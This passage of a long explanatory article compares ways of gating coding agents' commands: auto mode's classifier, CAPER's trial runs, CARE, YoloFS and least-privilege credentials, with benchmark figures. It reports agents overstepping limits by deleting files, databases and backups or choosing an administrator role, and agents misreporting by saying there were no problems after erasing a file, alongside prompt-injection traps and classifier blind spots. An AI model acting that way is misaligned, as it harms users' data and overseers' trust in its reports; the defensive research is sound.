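Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier reacts more to the size of an action than to whether the user authorized its target. It scrutinized commands that deleted several things at once but usually allowed a command that deleted one wrong branch. The miss rate was 94.4% for requests that named a single target and 77.6% for the broadest ones, although the mix of tasks explains part of that gap. Misses fell from 88.1% on low-impact systems to 74.7% on high-impact ones, but false blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. The classifier was more cautious on high-impact systems but not much better at telling the right target from the wrong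 one.

### Why the two miss rates differ

Ji and colleagues stress that their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work, while the independent test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, with names that might differ by a few characters. The classifier doesn't receive the output of the agent's queries, so it often had little basis for telling the targets apart. Anthropic warned at launch that auto mode might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or the classifier lacked context about the environment. The test was designed to make intent ambiguous, and the classifier often lacked context as well.

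File edits raised the miss rate further. When the agent couldn't find the expected command, it often edited a local file that represented the stored objects or the job queue. These edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. Editing a local file wouldn't delete anything from a real storage service, so these misses partly reflect the simulation. Similar misses would matter in a project whose files directly control a running system. Most edits inside the project folder still skip the classifier in the current version.

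Some of the test's labels are also debatable. The broadest prompts ask about "the stale jobs" without the word "my", yet the answer key still treats only the user's own jobs as authorized. The key also counts a block as a mistake when the user said only that a job "could use attention". By Anthropic's strict reading of intent, that remark probably wouldn't authorize a cancellation.

Even without the file edits, the independent test's miss rate of 70.3% is far above 30%, the top of the interval for Anthropic's own test. The most likely explanation is that the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly the request separates permitted targets from forbidden ones. Neither figure represents auto mode's miss rate in general. A developer working alone in one repository is closer to the conditions of Anthropic's test. Someone who asks an agent to clear a range of jobs on a shared cluster is closer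 to those of the independent test, and would do better to name each job.

Auto mode has also changed since the test in April 2026. Anthropic gave the classifier information about a repository's visibility and uncommitted changes after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the system with synthetic examples. The miss rate on those examples fell from 12% to 7%. The extra context helped, but the examples were adversarial, so the result is little evidence of how well the classifier catches an agent that oversteps while trying to help. The classifier also can't tell from either piece of information who owns a cluster job.

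### When the permission is on record

The authorization criterion works much better when the permission is written down. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 50 scenarios that each place one operation in four situations, two that permit it and two that forbid it. For example, a refund is permitted while a delegation of authority is active and forbidden after someone revokes the delegation. A gate that always blocks refunds, or always allows them, gets half the cases wrong. Three security experts, working separately, agreed on 186 of the 200 situations.

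Two of the eight automatic reviewers matched the experts' final labels on all 160 test cases. A filter trained to detect harmful content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, which is unsurprising because a forbidden refund contains no harmful language. Jing and colleagues then tested reviewers on 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control policies. Of the two that had matched every expert label, Qwen3.5-27B did better, judging 99.1% of the requests correctly. The other, GPT-OSS Safeguard, wrongly refused 174 of 767 permitted requests, often enough to disrupt ordinary work.

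These reviewers received the policy, the request and the evidence of permission together, but auto mode's classifier has to infer permission from a remark such as "clean up the PR". The deciding fact, such as who owns job `abc123`, may appear only in output the classifier never receives.

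## Blocking until the effects are known

A user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a project, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. `make` reads its instructions from a file called the Makefile, which differs from project to project. In an example from *Shall We Approve?*, `clean` deletes only the `build/` folder in one project, and the second half of the command recreates it. In another project, `clean` deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and the project's history.

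In both cases, cleaning a build is routine and the user asked for it in nearly those words. A gate that receives only the request and the command gets identical input from both projects, so it can't distinguish them. Under the approach described here, the gate should hold the command until the approver knows what it will do in this particular project, and then compare those effects with the request.

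Missing evidence is a reason to delay a command, even though most commands with unknown effects are harmless. A gate that refused them all would stop a lot of ordinary work, so how useful this criterion is depends on how easily the gate can get the evidence.

### The alleged deletion of 48,000 files

On 25 September 2026, TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The claim came from a Reddit post that has since been deleted.

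SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes how the deletion allegedly happened. The agent was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data, and one of its jobs was to rebuild a test environment. That environment contained Windows junctions, pointers that make a folder stored elsewhere appear in a second place. The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them into the live working files. The deletion also damaged the Git repository so badly that its file history could not be recovered.

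This is one user's allegation. SC Media UK presents it as fact but cites only TechRadar, so it isn't independent confirmation. The mechanism is plausible because a deletion that follows a junction removes whatever the junction points to. If the account is right, the task of rebuilding the test environment probably did authorize deleting the old one. An approver would have needed a list of the junctions inside the folder to see the danger.

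### What users and agents don't see

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 52 of them, a filter had judged a command by its wording and missed its effects. In 31, an approval prompt had given the user too little information. One prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorized whatever code the script contained.

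Like the users, the agents often did not detect the problem. In 68% of the reports that described harm or a demonstrated attack and recorded the agent's reaction, the agent continued as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that there had been no problems.

People rarely report deletions that went well, so the collection can't show how often agents cause damage. It does show a weakness in sending every uncertain command to a person. Someone who sees only `make clean` in a prompt has no more information about the Makefile than a model given the same text. The prompt needs to include the command's effects, or the person has to look them up.

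### How much a command's text reveals

The cheapest evidence is the command itself. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built a checker that extracts as much as it can from the text of a shell command. It first undoes common disguises, such as encoded text, and then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1. These cover the type of operation, the sensitivity of the files it names, known dangerous patterns and suspicious structure. CARE combines them as follows:

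$$\text{risk} = 0.3\,s_{\text{type}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{path}} + 0.3\,s_{\text{pattern}} + 0.1\,s_{\text{structure}}$$

CARE allows commands with a risk below 0.15 and blocks those at 0.35 or above. It sends commands in between to a language model, unless a single signal is strong enough to justify a block. For example, a command that would launch a hidden program whenever the shell closes scored 0.6 for its type and 0 for everything else. Its overall risk was 0.18, so CARE sent it to the model, which blocked it.

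On a test set of 549 commands, 220 of them dangerous, CARE blocked 75.91% of the dangerous commands and 0.91% of the safe ones. It took 2.32 milliseconds per command on average. Liu and colleagues calculate that if 1% of an agent's commands were dangerous, then out of 10,000 commands CARE would block about 76 dangerous ones and about 90 harmless ones, and miss 24 dangerous ones. More than half of the commands it blocked would be harmless.

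The location of the affected files mattered a lot. When Liu and colleagues removed the path score from the version without a language model, the share of dangerous commands it caught fell from 75.91% to 52.73%. CARE also resolves symbolic links, roughly the Linux counterpart of junctions, but only in paths that the command names, so it would likely miss a link inside a folder that the agent is about to delete.

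The language model made CARE worse at stopping attack commands written by another copy of the same model. Of 600 such commands, 37.33% got past the fixed scores and ran successfully. When the model decided the borderline cases, that rose to 52.50%, because it sometimes allowed commands that the scores had rightly flagged. Auto mode's second stage has a similar weakness. Neither version of CARE can do much about `make clean`, because the dangerous instruction is in the Makefile.

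### How CAPER gets the evidence

CAPER, the system presented in *Shall We Approve?*, runs a command provisionally and then decides whether to keep the result. The agent works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files, and CAPER handles each shell command in five steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container, so that it can restore the current state.
2. It runs the command inside the container with outside network access turned off, and holds back the output from the agent.
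3. While the command runs, a tracing program records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or contact a server.
4. CAPER condenses this record into a short effects report and gives it to a separate model, along with the user's task, the conversation so far and the command.
5. If the model allows the command, CAPER keeps the changed files and passes the output to the agent. If the model blocks it, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

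An allowed command runs only once, because CAPER keeps the result of the run it observed. After a block, the agent also receives an instruction to find a safer approach and not to retry the same operation in another form.

The report has to be short because most of a raw trace is irrelevant detail, such as a program loading its own components. On the SABER benchmark, described below, the median trace was 62.5 KB and the median report was 0.9 KB. The report keeps lasting file changes, attempted network connections and the command's visible output. For small text files, it includes the lines that changed. For output and network connections, it also lists what the same process had read beforehand, which can reveal that a program opened a password file just before contacting a server. It leaves out credential values and gives the number of events omitted.

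In one recorded case, the agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a project script meant to check dependencies. According to the effects report, the script read `.env`, a settings file that often holds access keys, and then tried to reach three network addresses. The approver blocked it because a dependency check doesn't need to do either. Nothing in the request or the command text would have raised suspicion.

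The approver's instructions also warn that a command isn't safe just because the report shows no network activity or use of credentials. A command can prepare harm for later, for example by adding code that will run at the next installation.

### Testing on SABER and YoloFS-Ext

The evaluation of CAPER used two benchmarks. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, built 716 tasks in which an agent works on a realistic project inside a container. The user's request is always legitimate on its face, but there are three kinds of trap:

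- In 289 tasks, someone has hidden malicious instructions in a file, a build setting or a tool's output.
- In 186, nothing is malicious, but the agent can choose a dangerous shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do.
- In 241, a README file, a comment or a setting indicates that carrying out the request directly would be unsafe.

Hu and colleagues judged agents by their actions rather than their statements. They checked each agent's commands and the resulting changes against rules written for each task and general rules against harms such as leaking data. A language model could add violations that the rules had missed but could not remove any. Not counting runs in which the agent simply failed, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of harmful runs among the 13 models tested without a gate, at 54.7%. Averaged across models, the rate was highest, at 82.5%, in tasks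 where the workspace contained a warning. The agents had access to the warning in those tasks but seldom changed what they did in response.

The second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, isolates the problem in the `make clean` example. Each of its 102 dangerous tasks asks the agent to do something ordinary by running a particular tool, such as deploying a project with `./run.sh`. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file that the request doesn't mention. The damaging code may be in a readable script, behind a Makefile, at the end of a chain of scripts, or in a compiled program whose source is missing.

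Every dangerous task has a *safe twin* with the same request, command and files, except that the tool's code is harmless. Blocking the tool in a safe twin is always a mistake, so the twins show whether an approver scores well on the dangerous tasks only because it blocks every script.

CAPER's evaluation used the 682 SABER tasks that need only a shell. Every row of the table used the same model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent. TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are models trained to recognize unsafe requests or actions. YoloFS lets the agent inspect and undo its changes after each command.

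| System | SABER: harmful outcomes | YoloFS-Ext: harmful outcomes | YoloFS-Ext: safe twins blocked |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | n/a |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | n/a |
| Auto mode, with a substituted classifier | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
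| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

CAPER left the least harm on both benchmarks and blocked only one of the 102 safe twins. The systems that judged text barely distinguished dangerous tasks from their safe twins. CARE, for example, blocked the tool in 2.0% of the dangerous tasks and 2.0% of the safe ones. TS-Guard did worse than no approval. It blocked 38.9% of all commands on YoloFS-Ext but seldom the harmful one, so it may have stopped the agent from inspecting the tool before running it.

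The researchers tested auto mode by running the official Claude Code program with its classifier model replaced by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which CAPER also used as its approver. Using the same model makes the comparison of the two designs fairer, but the product Anthropic ships, with its own classifier model, might do better or worse. When the researchers put CAPER inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier, the rate of harmful outcomes on SABER fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. On YoloFS-Ext the drop was much larger, from 62.7% to 6.9%.

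Each system attempted each task only once, but CAPER's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. On SABER, CAPER's 95% interval is 5.0% to 9.1%, and auto mode's is 12.2% to 18.0%.

The researchers also corrected SABER's scoring rules, which had counted some harmless commands as violations. One rule treated a text search for `scp`, the name of a file-copying program, as running that program. It's a little uncomfortable that the researchers revised a test of their own system, but they applied the new rules to every system. CAPER also led under the original rules, with a rate of 9.0% compared with 16.0% to 23.4% for the other six systems.

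The 1.0% figure may understate how intrusive CAPER is, because it counts only blocks of the command that runs the tool. CAPER blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 YoloFS-Ext tasks, so it must have blocked a command in at least five safe twins. On SABER, it blocked at least one command in 78.8% of tasks. With CAPER, the agent safely completed 48.6% of SABER tasks, compared with 57.4% without approval, and more often refused or stopped to ask the user. Some of those refusals were presumably right, since every SABER task contains a trap.

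### What observing the effects adds

The most informative experiment used the same approver model throughout and changed only the information it received. This tests whether the evidence helps or CAPER simply has a good approver.

| What the approver received | Harmful outcomes | Safe twins blocked |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Conversation, command and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
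| Conversation, command and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects only | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Without the effects report, the approver already prevented harm fairly well, but it also blocked most of the harmless tools. Developers would soon turn off an approver that blocked three in five legitimate builds and deployments.

To produce the predictions, the same model read the command and the files it referred to, following scripts up to three levels deep. Harm fell to 3.9%, but false blocks didn't fall, partly because the model couldn't read compiled programs and the approver blocked every safe twin that used one. The approver also blocked 46.2% of the safe twins whose tool was a single readable script. A prediction that a script would probably do no damage apparently left too much doubt for the approver to allow it.

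Observing the effects did not reduce harm more than predicting them did. The difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is four tasks out of 102, which could easily be chance. Observation helped by letting the approver stop blocking harmless tools. This result is the best evidence for running a command provisionally, and it is also evidence against blocking whenever the effects are uncertain.

Surprisingly, removing the conversation seems to have improved the results in the last row. The conversation may have given the approver reasons to excuse the damage, much as auto mode's classifier accepts vague remarks as consent. YoloFS-Ext is also unusually easy to judge without the request, since the hidden damage always falls on a file that the request neither names nor produces. If a user had asked the agent to delete `src/`, the effects alone would look just as bad, and the approver would need to see the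 request to know the user wanted the deletion. The benchmark doesn't test how well CAPER handles such cases.

The quality of the approver matters too. When a weaker model received the observed effects, it blocked 4.9% of safe twins instead of 53.9%. But harmful outcomes rose from 25.5% to 33.3%, so it often allowed the damage even though it had the evidence.

### Why undoing afterwards did worse

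Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS on roughly the idea that if a system can restore every file, it may not need to decide anything in advance. YoloFS holds an agent's changes in a separate layer, so the real files stay unchanged until the user accepts the changes. After each command, the agent receives a summary of what changed and can return to an earlier state. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS can ask the user before an agent opens a sensitive file.

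In the original evaluation, Claude Code noticed and undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks. In the other three, it noticed the changes but explained them away. In one, a script copied a project's source code to a deployment folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment behaviour. Zhong and colleagues point out that the user could still have rejected all three changes at the final review.

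The larger test on YoloFS-Ext found the same weakness. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. Undoing worked well when the agent used it, but the agent first had to recognize that its own command had produced a wrong result. CAPER gives that judgement to a separate model.

Undoing actions also left more useful work unfinished. With YoloFS, the agent safely completed 22.5% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 60.8% with CAPER. Part of this gap comes from the surrounding software, because YoloFS ran inside Claude Code and CAPER's main test did not. With CAPER inside Claude Code, the agent safely completed 40.2%, which is the fairer comparison. CAPER's explanations probably account for some of the remaining gap. In one task, a database migration also dropped three tables.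 CAPER reported that the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script.

This test put YoloFS at somewhat of a disadvantage because the researchers reproduced the agent's summaries and undo commands but not the permission prompts, and they judged the files before any user review. An attentive user might have caught some of the 36 harmful results. On SABER, YoloFS had slightly more harmful outcomes than no approval, 21.2% against 19.7%. The researchers attribute this to the fact that nobody can recall a credential after an agent has sent it. But the difference could be due to chance, and the two runs used different agent software, so it isn't evidence that YoloFS makes agents more dangerous.

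### Effects that a trial run cannot show

CAPER turns off the network because it can restore files in its container but can't undo a change to an outside service. This limits what it can detect about many of the most serious actions. In the PocketOS case, CAPER would have recorded an attempt to contact Railway, but nothing inside the container could have shown that the volume held production data or that deleting it would remove the backups. A developer can let CAPER reach approved sites to download packages, because the downloads stay in the container, but letting it test a request to delete cloud storage would delete the real storage.

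A tool may also behave differently between runs. This is a problem for later uses of the tool, but not for the command under review, because CAPER keeps the run it observed. A script might delete files only on the first of the month, or an attacker might write one that does nothing harmful when it detects a container. An attacker could also split the damage across several commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to CAPER in these ways.

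CAPER reviews only shell commands, so direct file edits and calls to other tools, such as a cloud provider's, never go through a trial run. The tool call for a file edit contains the change, so there is less to discover, but the edit can still ruin a configuration file.

Knowing an action's effects doesn't establish who owns the affected object. The approver has to get that from the request or from a record of ownership.

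The method took little time and money on the benchmarks. The approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, about as long as without the effects report. The container work added about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. Each SABER task cost 1.9 cents, including about half a cent for the agent itself. These workspaces were small, and taking snapshots and comparing files would probably take longer in a large company's repository.

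### Cheaper checks of the workspace

A gate can sometimes get the fact it needs without running the command it is judging. In August 2026, Anthropic described a check that gives auto mode's classifier the output of `git status` before a command that could discard unrecorded changes, such as `git reset --hard`. The output lists the files with unrecorded changes, so the reset loses no such work if the list is empty. If the list includes files the user has been editing, the classifier has a good reason to block the command.

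Running `git status` is fast and can't damage anything. It lists the changed files but doesn't show how much work they contain or whether the user still wants it. By default it also leaves out ignored files, which Zhong and colleagues note are often the large or sensitive ones, so a deletion that includes them needs a different check.

The same approach would suit other well-known commands. Before an agent deletes a folder on Windows, a gate could list the junctions inside it, which might have prevented the alleged loss of 48,218 files. Before the agent runs `make clean`, the gate could run `make -n clean`, which normally prints the commands without running them. The output would show a command to delete `src/`, but if the Makefile calls a script or a compiled program, it would show only the name of that script or program.

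Someone has to anticipate each of these checks and connect it to a particular command. That is practical for `git reset --hard`, whose danger is well understood, but not for every tool a project might contain. A provisional run is better for unfamiliar project code. For a request to an outside service, the gate may be able to look up the target first, for example by querying the cloud provider to find which environment a volume belongs to. If it can't, the effects remain unknown, and the action should wait for someone who can find out.

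## Limiting the agent's authority in advance

An agent without credentials for a production database cannot delete it, even if the agent decides to and the gate approves. This is why an agent's authority should be limited before a session starts. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) traces prompt injection and several other failures to one cause: agents use real authority based on model judgements that may be wrong or manipulated. Better detection reduces the risk but can't remove it, so explicit constraints should determine what the agent can do.

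Rough arithmetic supports this. If Anthropic's 17% miss rate for overeager actions holds, misses are independent, and an agent proposes six such actions in a year, there is about a 67% chance that at least one gets through. An action that requires a credential the agent doesn't have will fail every time. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) recommends making an agent's room to act "explicit, bounded, observable, and enforceable before the agent decides how to use it".

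### What each measure prevents

*Least privilege* means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. An agent fixing a failing test needs to edit code and run tests, but not to change the pipeline that deploys the code. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle to which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments the tool accepts, what data it returns, and how much authority a subagent receives. For example, a developer who lets an agent query a customer database could hide the tool for deleting tables, restrict queries to one table, and mask email addresses in the results.

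| Measure | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Task-scoped token | Using a token for one job on an unrelated resource | Damage to whatever the token covers |
| Short-lived token | Using an old token found in a file or log | Damage while the token is valid |
| Separate staging and production credentials | A mistake in testing that reaches live data | Someone gives the agent the production credential anyway |
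| File sandbox | Reading keys or changing files outside the project | Loss of unrecorded work inside the project |
| Network sandbox | Contacting servers that nobody approved | Misuse of an approved service |
| Delayed deletion | Immediate permanent loss | Nobody notices before the delay ends |
| Backups outside the agent's reach | Loss of everything the backup contains | Loss of changes made since the last backup |

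*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* suggests that a separate service issue a new short-lived credential for each operation, so that a secret leaked into a log soon stops working. This might have protected PocketOS, whose agent found a token in an unrelated file. But the deletion took nine seconds, so even a five-minute token gives an agent time to make a mistake with access it is supposed to have.

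A sandbox doesn't limit what an agent can do elsewhere with the credentials it holds. *Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization*, a post from the software vendor Permit.io, makes this point about an isolated agent with broad GitHub and cloud credentials. Permit.io has a commercial interest in the problem, but the argument is sound. The post also lists access that developers tend to overlook, such as logged-in command-line tools and open browser sessions.

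Backups need protection from the agent too. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course site DataTalks.Club, had Claude Code manage his servers with Terraform, a program that creates or destroys cloud resources from a written description. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, while the agent was cleaning up duplicates, he gave it a file describing his live infrastructure, and it ran Terraform's `destroy` command. This deleted 2.5 years of records and the snapshots Grigorev had counted on as backups. Amazon support helped him restore the data within about a day.

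Grigorev admitted in his account, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Claude AI wipes German founder’s production database, Indian-origin peer slams ‘childish’ prompt*, that he had not fully tested restoring a backup. He has since added deletion protection and regular restore tests, and he now runs every destructive action himself. Deletion protection helps only if the agent's credential doesn't allow the agent to turn it off.

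### Codex's sandbox and auto mode's classifier

Codex confines the agent to a sandbox in advance. Routine commands run inside it without review, and only requests to go beyond it need approval from the user or a reviewing agent. Claude Code's auto mode instead sends most shell commands to its classifier, including those that could affect only the project.

Suppose an agent runs a project's tests and then pushes the result to GitHub. Codex can run the tests without review, and its reviewer checks the push because it needs network access. In auto mode, the classifier normally reviews both commands. Codex's design requires fewer judgements, and a mistaken judgement about the tests can't expose files that the sandbox protects. But a test script could erase uncommitted work in the project folder without any review. Commands that need outside access also still depend on the reviewer's judgement.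 In the PocketOS case, contacting Railway required the network, so Codex's reviewer would have had to recognize the danger.

Anthropic commissioned the only direct test of the two products from the testing company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded under full access and 5.83% under automatic review. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without any safeguards, so most of the difference between the products probably comes from the models. The result is thus little evidence that reviewing each command works better than setting a boundary first. OpenAI also released a new version of its reviewer after the test.

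### A billing request and an administrator role

An Anthropic employee wanted read-only billing access, but Claude chose a full administrator role. Auto mode caught the mismatch by reviewing that single action.

Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude's credential could have granted that role. If it could, the agent already had nearly full control, because anyone who can grant any role can obtain any access. An administrator could instead have issued a credential that can grant only billing roles. The cloud provider would then have refused to grant the administrator role even if the classifier had missed it. This requires someone to anticipate the task, which is easy for billing access and harder for a request such as "fix our permissions".

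### The Opus 5 database reset

A developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the incident to 28 July and quotes a Reddit post in which the developer complained that the agent had wiped the entire database within ten minutes and that older models had never done so.

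Antipov (2026) retells the events from the post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares versions of a database's structure. To do this, Prisma can use a "shadow" database, a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the address of the production database as the shadow database, so Prisma dropped all 22 tables. The site lost its users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Backups saved only part of the data, but the developer eventually recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The published accounts appear to rest on the developer's report, and none cites independent confirmation.

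A rule that looks for deletion commands could easily have missed this one, since comparing database structures is usually harmless. A credential that could only read production data would have made the reset fail, and a separate test database would have given the agent a database it could safely empty. Antipov lists both among the recommended precautions. They would have been less convenient for the developer, because someone would still have had to apply the finished repair to the live site.

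### How tightly permissions fit a task

*Ajar* measures how much unneeded access a defence leaves open. Its 97 tasks come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, messaging, travel and office work. For each task, the paper tests the defence on tool calls that the task needs and calls that it doesn't. In one task, a user asks the agent to adjust the rent after a notice from the landlord. The agent has to change standing order 7, so a defence that also lets it redirect standing order 6 to a stranger's account leaves dangerous access open.

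The researchers calculated the *leakage* of each defence as

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\sum_{c} w(c)\,a(c)}{\sum_{c} w(c)}$$

where the sums cover every call $c$ that the task doesn't need, and $a(c)$ is 1 if the defence allows the call and 0 if it blocks it. The weight $w(c)$ rises from 1 for a reversible action that affects only the user, such as reading a calendar, to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. Since blocking everything would give a perfect score of zero, the researchers also recorded how many needed calls each defence allowed and how many tasks the agent completed.

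The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions. The researchers built the first and last rows from the correct answers as reference points.

| Defence | Leakage | Needed calls allowed | Tasks completed without and with the defence |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| List of permitted tool names | 35.5% | 100% | n/a |
| Auto mode | 30.1% | n/a | 92.4%, 89.0% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 85.6%, 50.5% |
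| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 87.6%, 87.6% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 86.6%, 64.9% |
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 85.6%, 74.2% |
| List of permitted tools and exact arguments | 0.2% | 91% | n/a |

A list of only the tool names a task requires still leaves open more than a third of the weighted total of unneeded access. A coding agent with permission to use a "delete database" tool could likewise delete either the test database or the live one, so the permission has to specify the target as well as the tool.

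In AC4A, a model writes the policy once, before the agent acts, while in Progent a model writes an initial policy and updates it as tool results arrive. The two systems leak about equally, but agents completed far more tasks with Progent. Because the systems differ in other ways, Progent was also tested with its initial policy frozen. Leakage rose from 10.3% to 16.1%, while the share of needed calls allowed fell only slightly, from 90.2% to 88.8%. Someone who writes all the permissions in advance doesn't know which file or account the task will involve. This favours a fixed outer limit, such as no production access, with narrower permissions inside it that can change during the task.

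Auto mode left much more access open than the other four defences but reduced task completion by only 3.4 percentage points. It is designed to stop dangerous actions, so it will usually allow an unneeded look at a calendar. But the weighting already counts such harmless calls for less, so they can't account for the whole gap. The researchers could also score auto mode only on calls its agent agreed to make.

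None of these tasks involves coding, and 73% of the labels for needed and unneeded calls rest on the researchers' own rules, without confirmation from AgentDojo's checks. The ranking of the four tighter defences is also uncertain because their intervals overlap. Auto mode's higher leakage is clearer, staying between 30% and 31% over three runs.

A developer might want the agent to work out its own permissions. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (2026) tests this with AuthBench, a set of 120 realistic terminal tasks with human-reviewed permissions. The model receives a task and its environment and writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, change or run. Programs check whether the policy lets the agent finish the task and whether it allows an attack.

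According to a machine-written summary on PulseAugur, current models often grant too much access and also leave out permissions that the task needs. A policy could give the agent access to a user's whole home folder but not to the program that runs the tests. Making every policy stricter would correct the first error but worsen the second. According to the summary, models did better when they first drafted a broad policy and then tightened it.

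### When work needs network or host access

Engineers often need to download packages, install system software or contact a cloud service, and strict limits get in the way. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured this cost on 89 terminal tasks. They tested 12 coding agents, each a particular model running in particular agent software, three times per task at three levels of restriction:

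- At the open level, the agent had full administrator rights, network access and a writable file system.
- At the middle level, it lost its administrator rights, but the network and file system stayed open.
- At the strictest level, it could contact only a fixed list of sites based on 205 approved domains and write only to a few folders, with further limits on gaining extra rights.

Every agent's success rate was lower at the strictest level than at the open one, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its average cost per task was 16.0% to 167.3% higher. Grok 4.5 had the largest rise in cost even though its success rate fell the least. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success rate, but its cost rose by only 21.4%.

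Part of the loss was unavoidable because seven tasks require something that the strictest policy forbids. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% at the open level to 66.9% at the middle level and 65.1% at the strictest. About three-quarters of that drop came when the agents lost administrator rights, before Davidovich and colleagues restricted the network or files. This weakens the claim that network limits make agents useless, at least when the list of approved sites is as long as this one.

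The loss was also fairly predictable from whether the benchmark's own solution still worked under the strictest policy. On the 50 tasks where it did, success fell by only 2.0 points, which could be chance. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, success fell by 15.8 points. A team could similarly run its existing build and test scripts in the sandbox before giving the sandbox to an agent. If a script fails, the team can either grant the access it needs or keep that work for a person.

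The benchmark was written for open containers, so the restrictions would probably cause smaller losses in projects that ordinary users can already build. Davidovich and colleagues also measured only these losses, not how much harm the restrictions prevent.

A network sandbox gives less protection when its list of approved sites is long. In another incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode stopped it. A network sandbox would have stopped it only if that site was not on the list, and developers often need code-sharing sites for their work.

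### The work of configuring permissions

Each new capability needs another permission, and someone has to decide how broad to make it. There may be no single correct answer. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. For 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's cloud services, two or more smallest sets of permissions would each suffice but authorized different operations. For Google, the figure was 3.2%. For example, two permissions might each let an agent read a shared document, but one also exposes the user's calendar and the other exposes colleagues' files. The principle of least privilege doesn't determine which is better, so a person has to decide which exposure matters less. Vendors' risk levels may not help, since Microsoft gives the same level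 to a permission that allows 11 operations and one that allows 355.

Software can help find permissions that an agent doesn't need. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the permissions requested in a project's instruction files are necessary. It removes one permission, repeats the task in the restricted sandbox and runs the functional tests. If the tests pass both with and without the permission, the task didn't need it. Shi and colleagues designed this to find instruction files that an attacker has altered, but a team could trim its own permissions in the same way. The team would have to test a representative set of tasks, because a permission that one task doesn't need may be necessary for another.

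An agent can instead start with few permissions and receive more when its work requires them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) accepts that useful agents need authority that can change, and proposes treating the more consequential changes more strictly. Starting with few permissions reduces the initial configuration, but it again requires an approver, this time to judge requests for access.

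### When a narrow token is still too broad

An agent whose token covers only the staging database can still delete that database when a colleague needs it. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues make a related criticism of OAuth, a common standard for giving programs limited access to online services. OAuth grants permission for a type of operation, such as making transfers, even when the user's task implies only one transfer of 100 dollars to Bob. Under their alternative, submitting the task authorizes only the specific operations it implies.

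For other calls, PAuth opens a permission dialog and lets the user decide instead of refusing outright, according to *Beyond OAuth* (2026). PAuth also has to work out what the task implies. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that this can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may request more than the user intended. Very narrow permissions therefore have the same problem as auto mode when a user says "clean up the PR".

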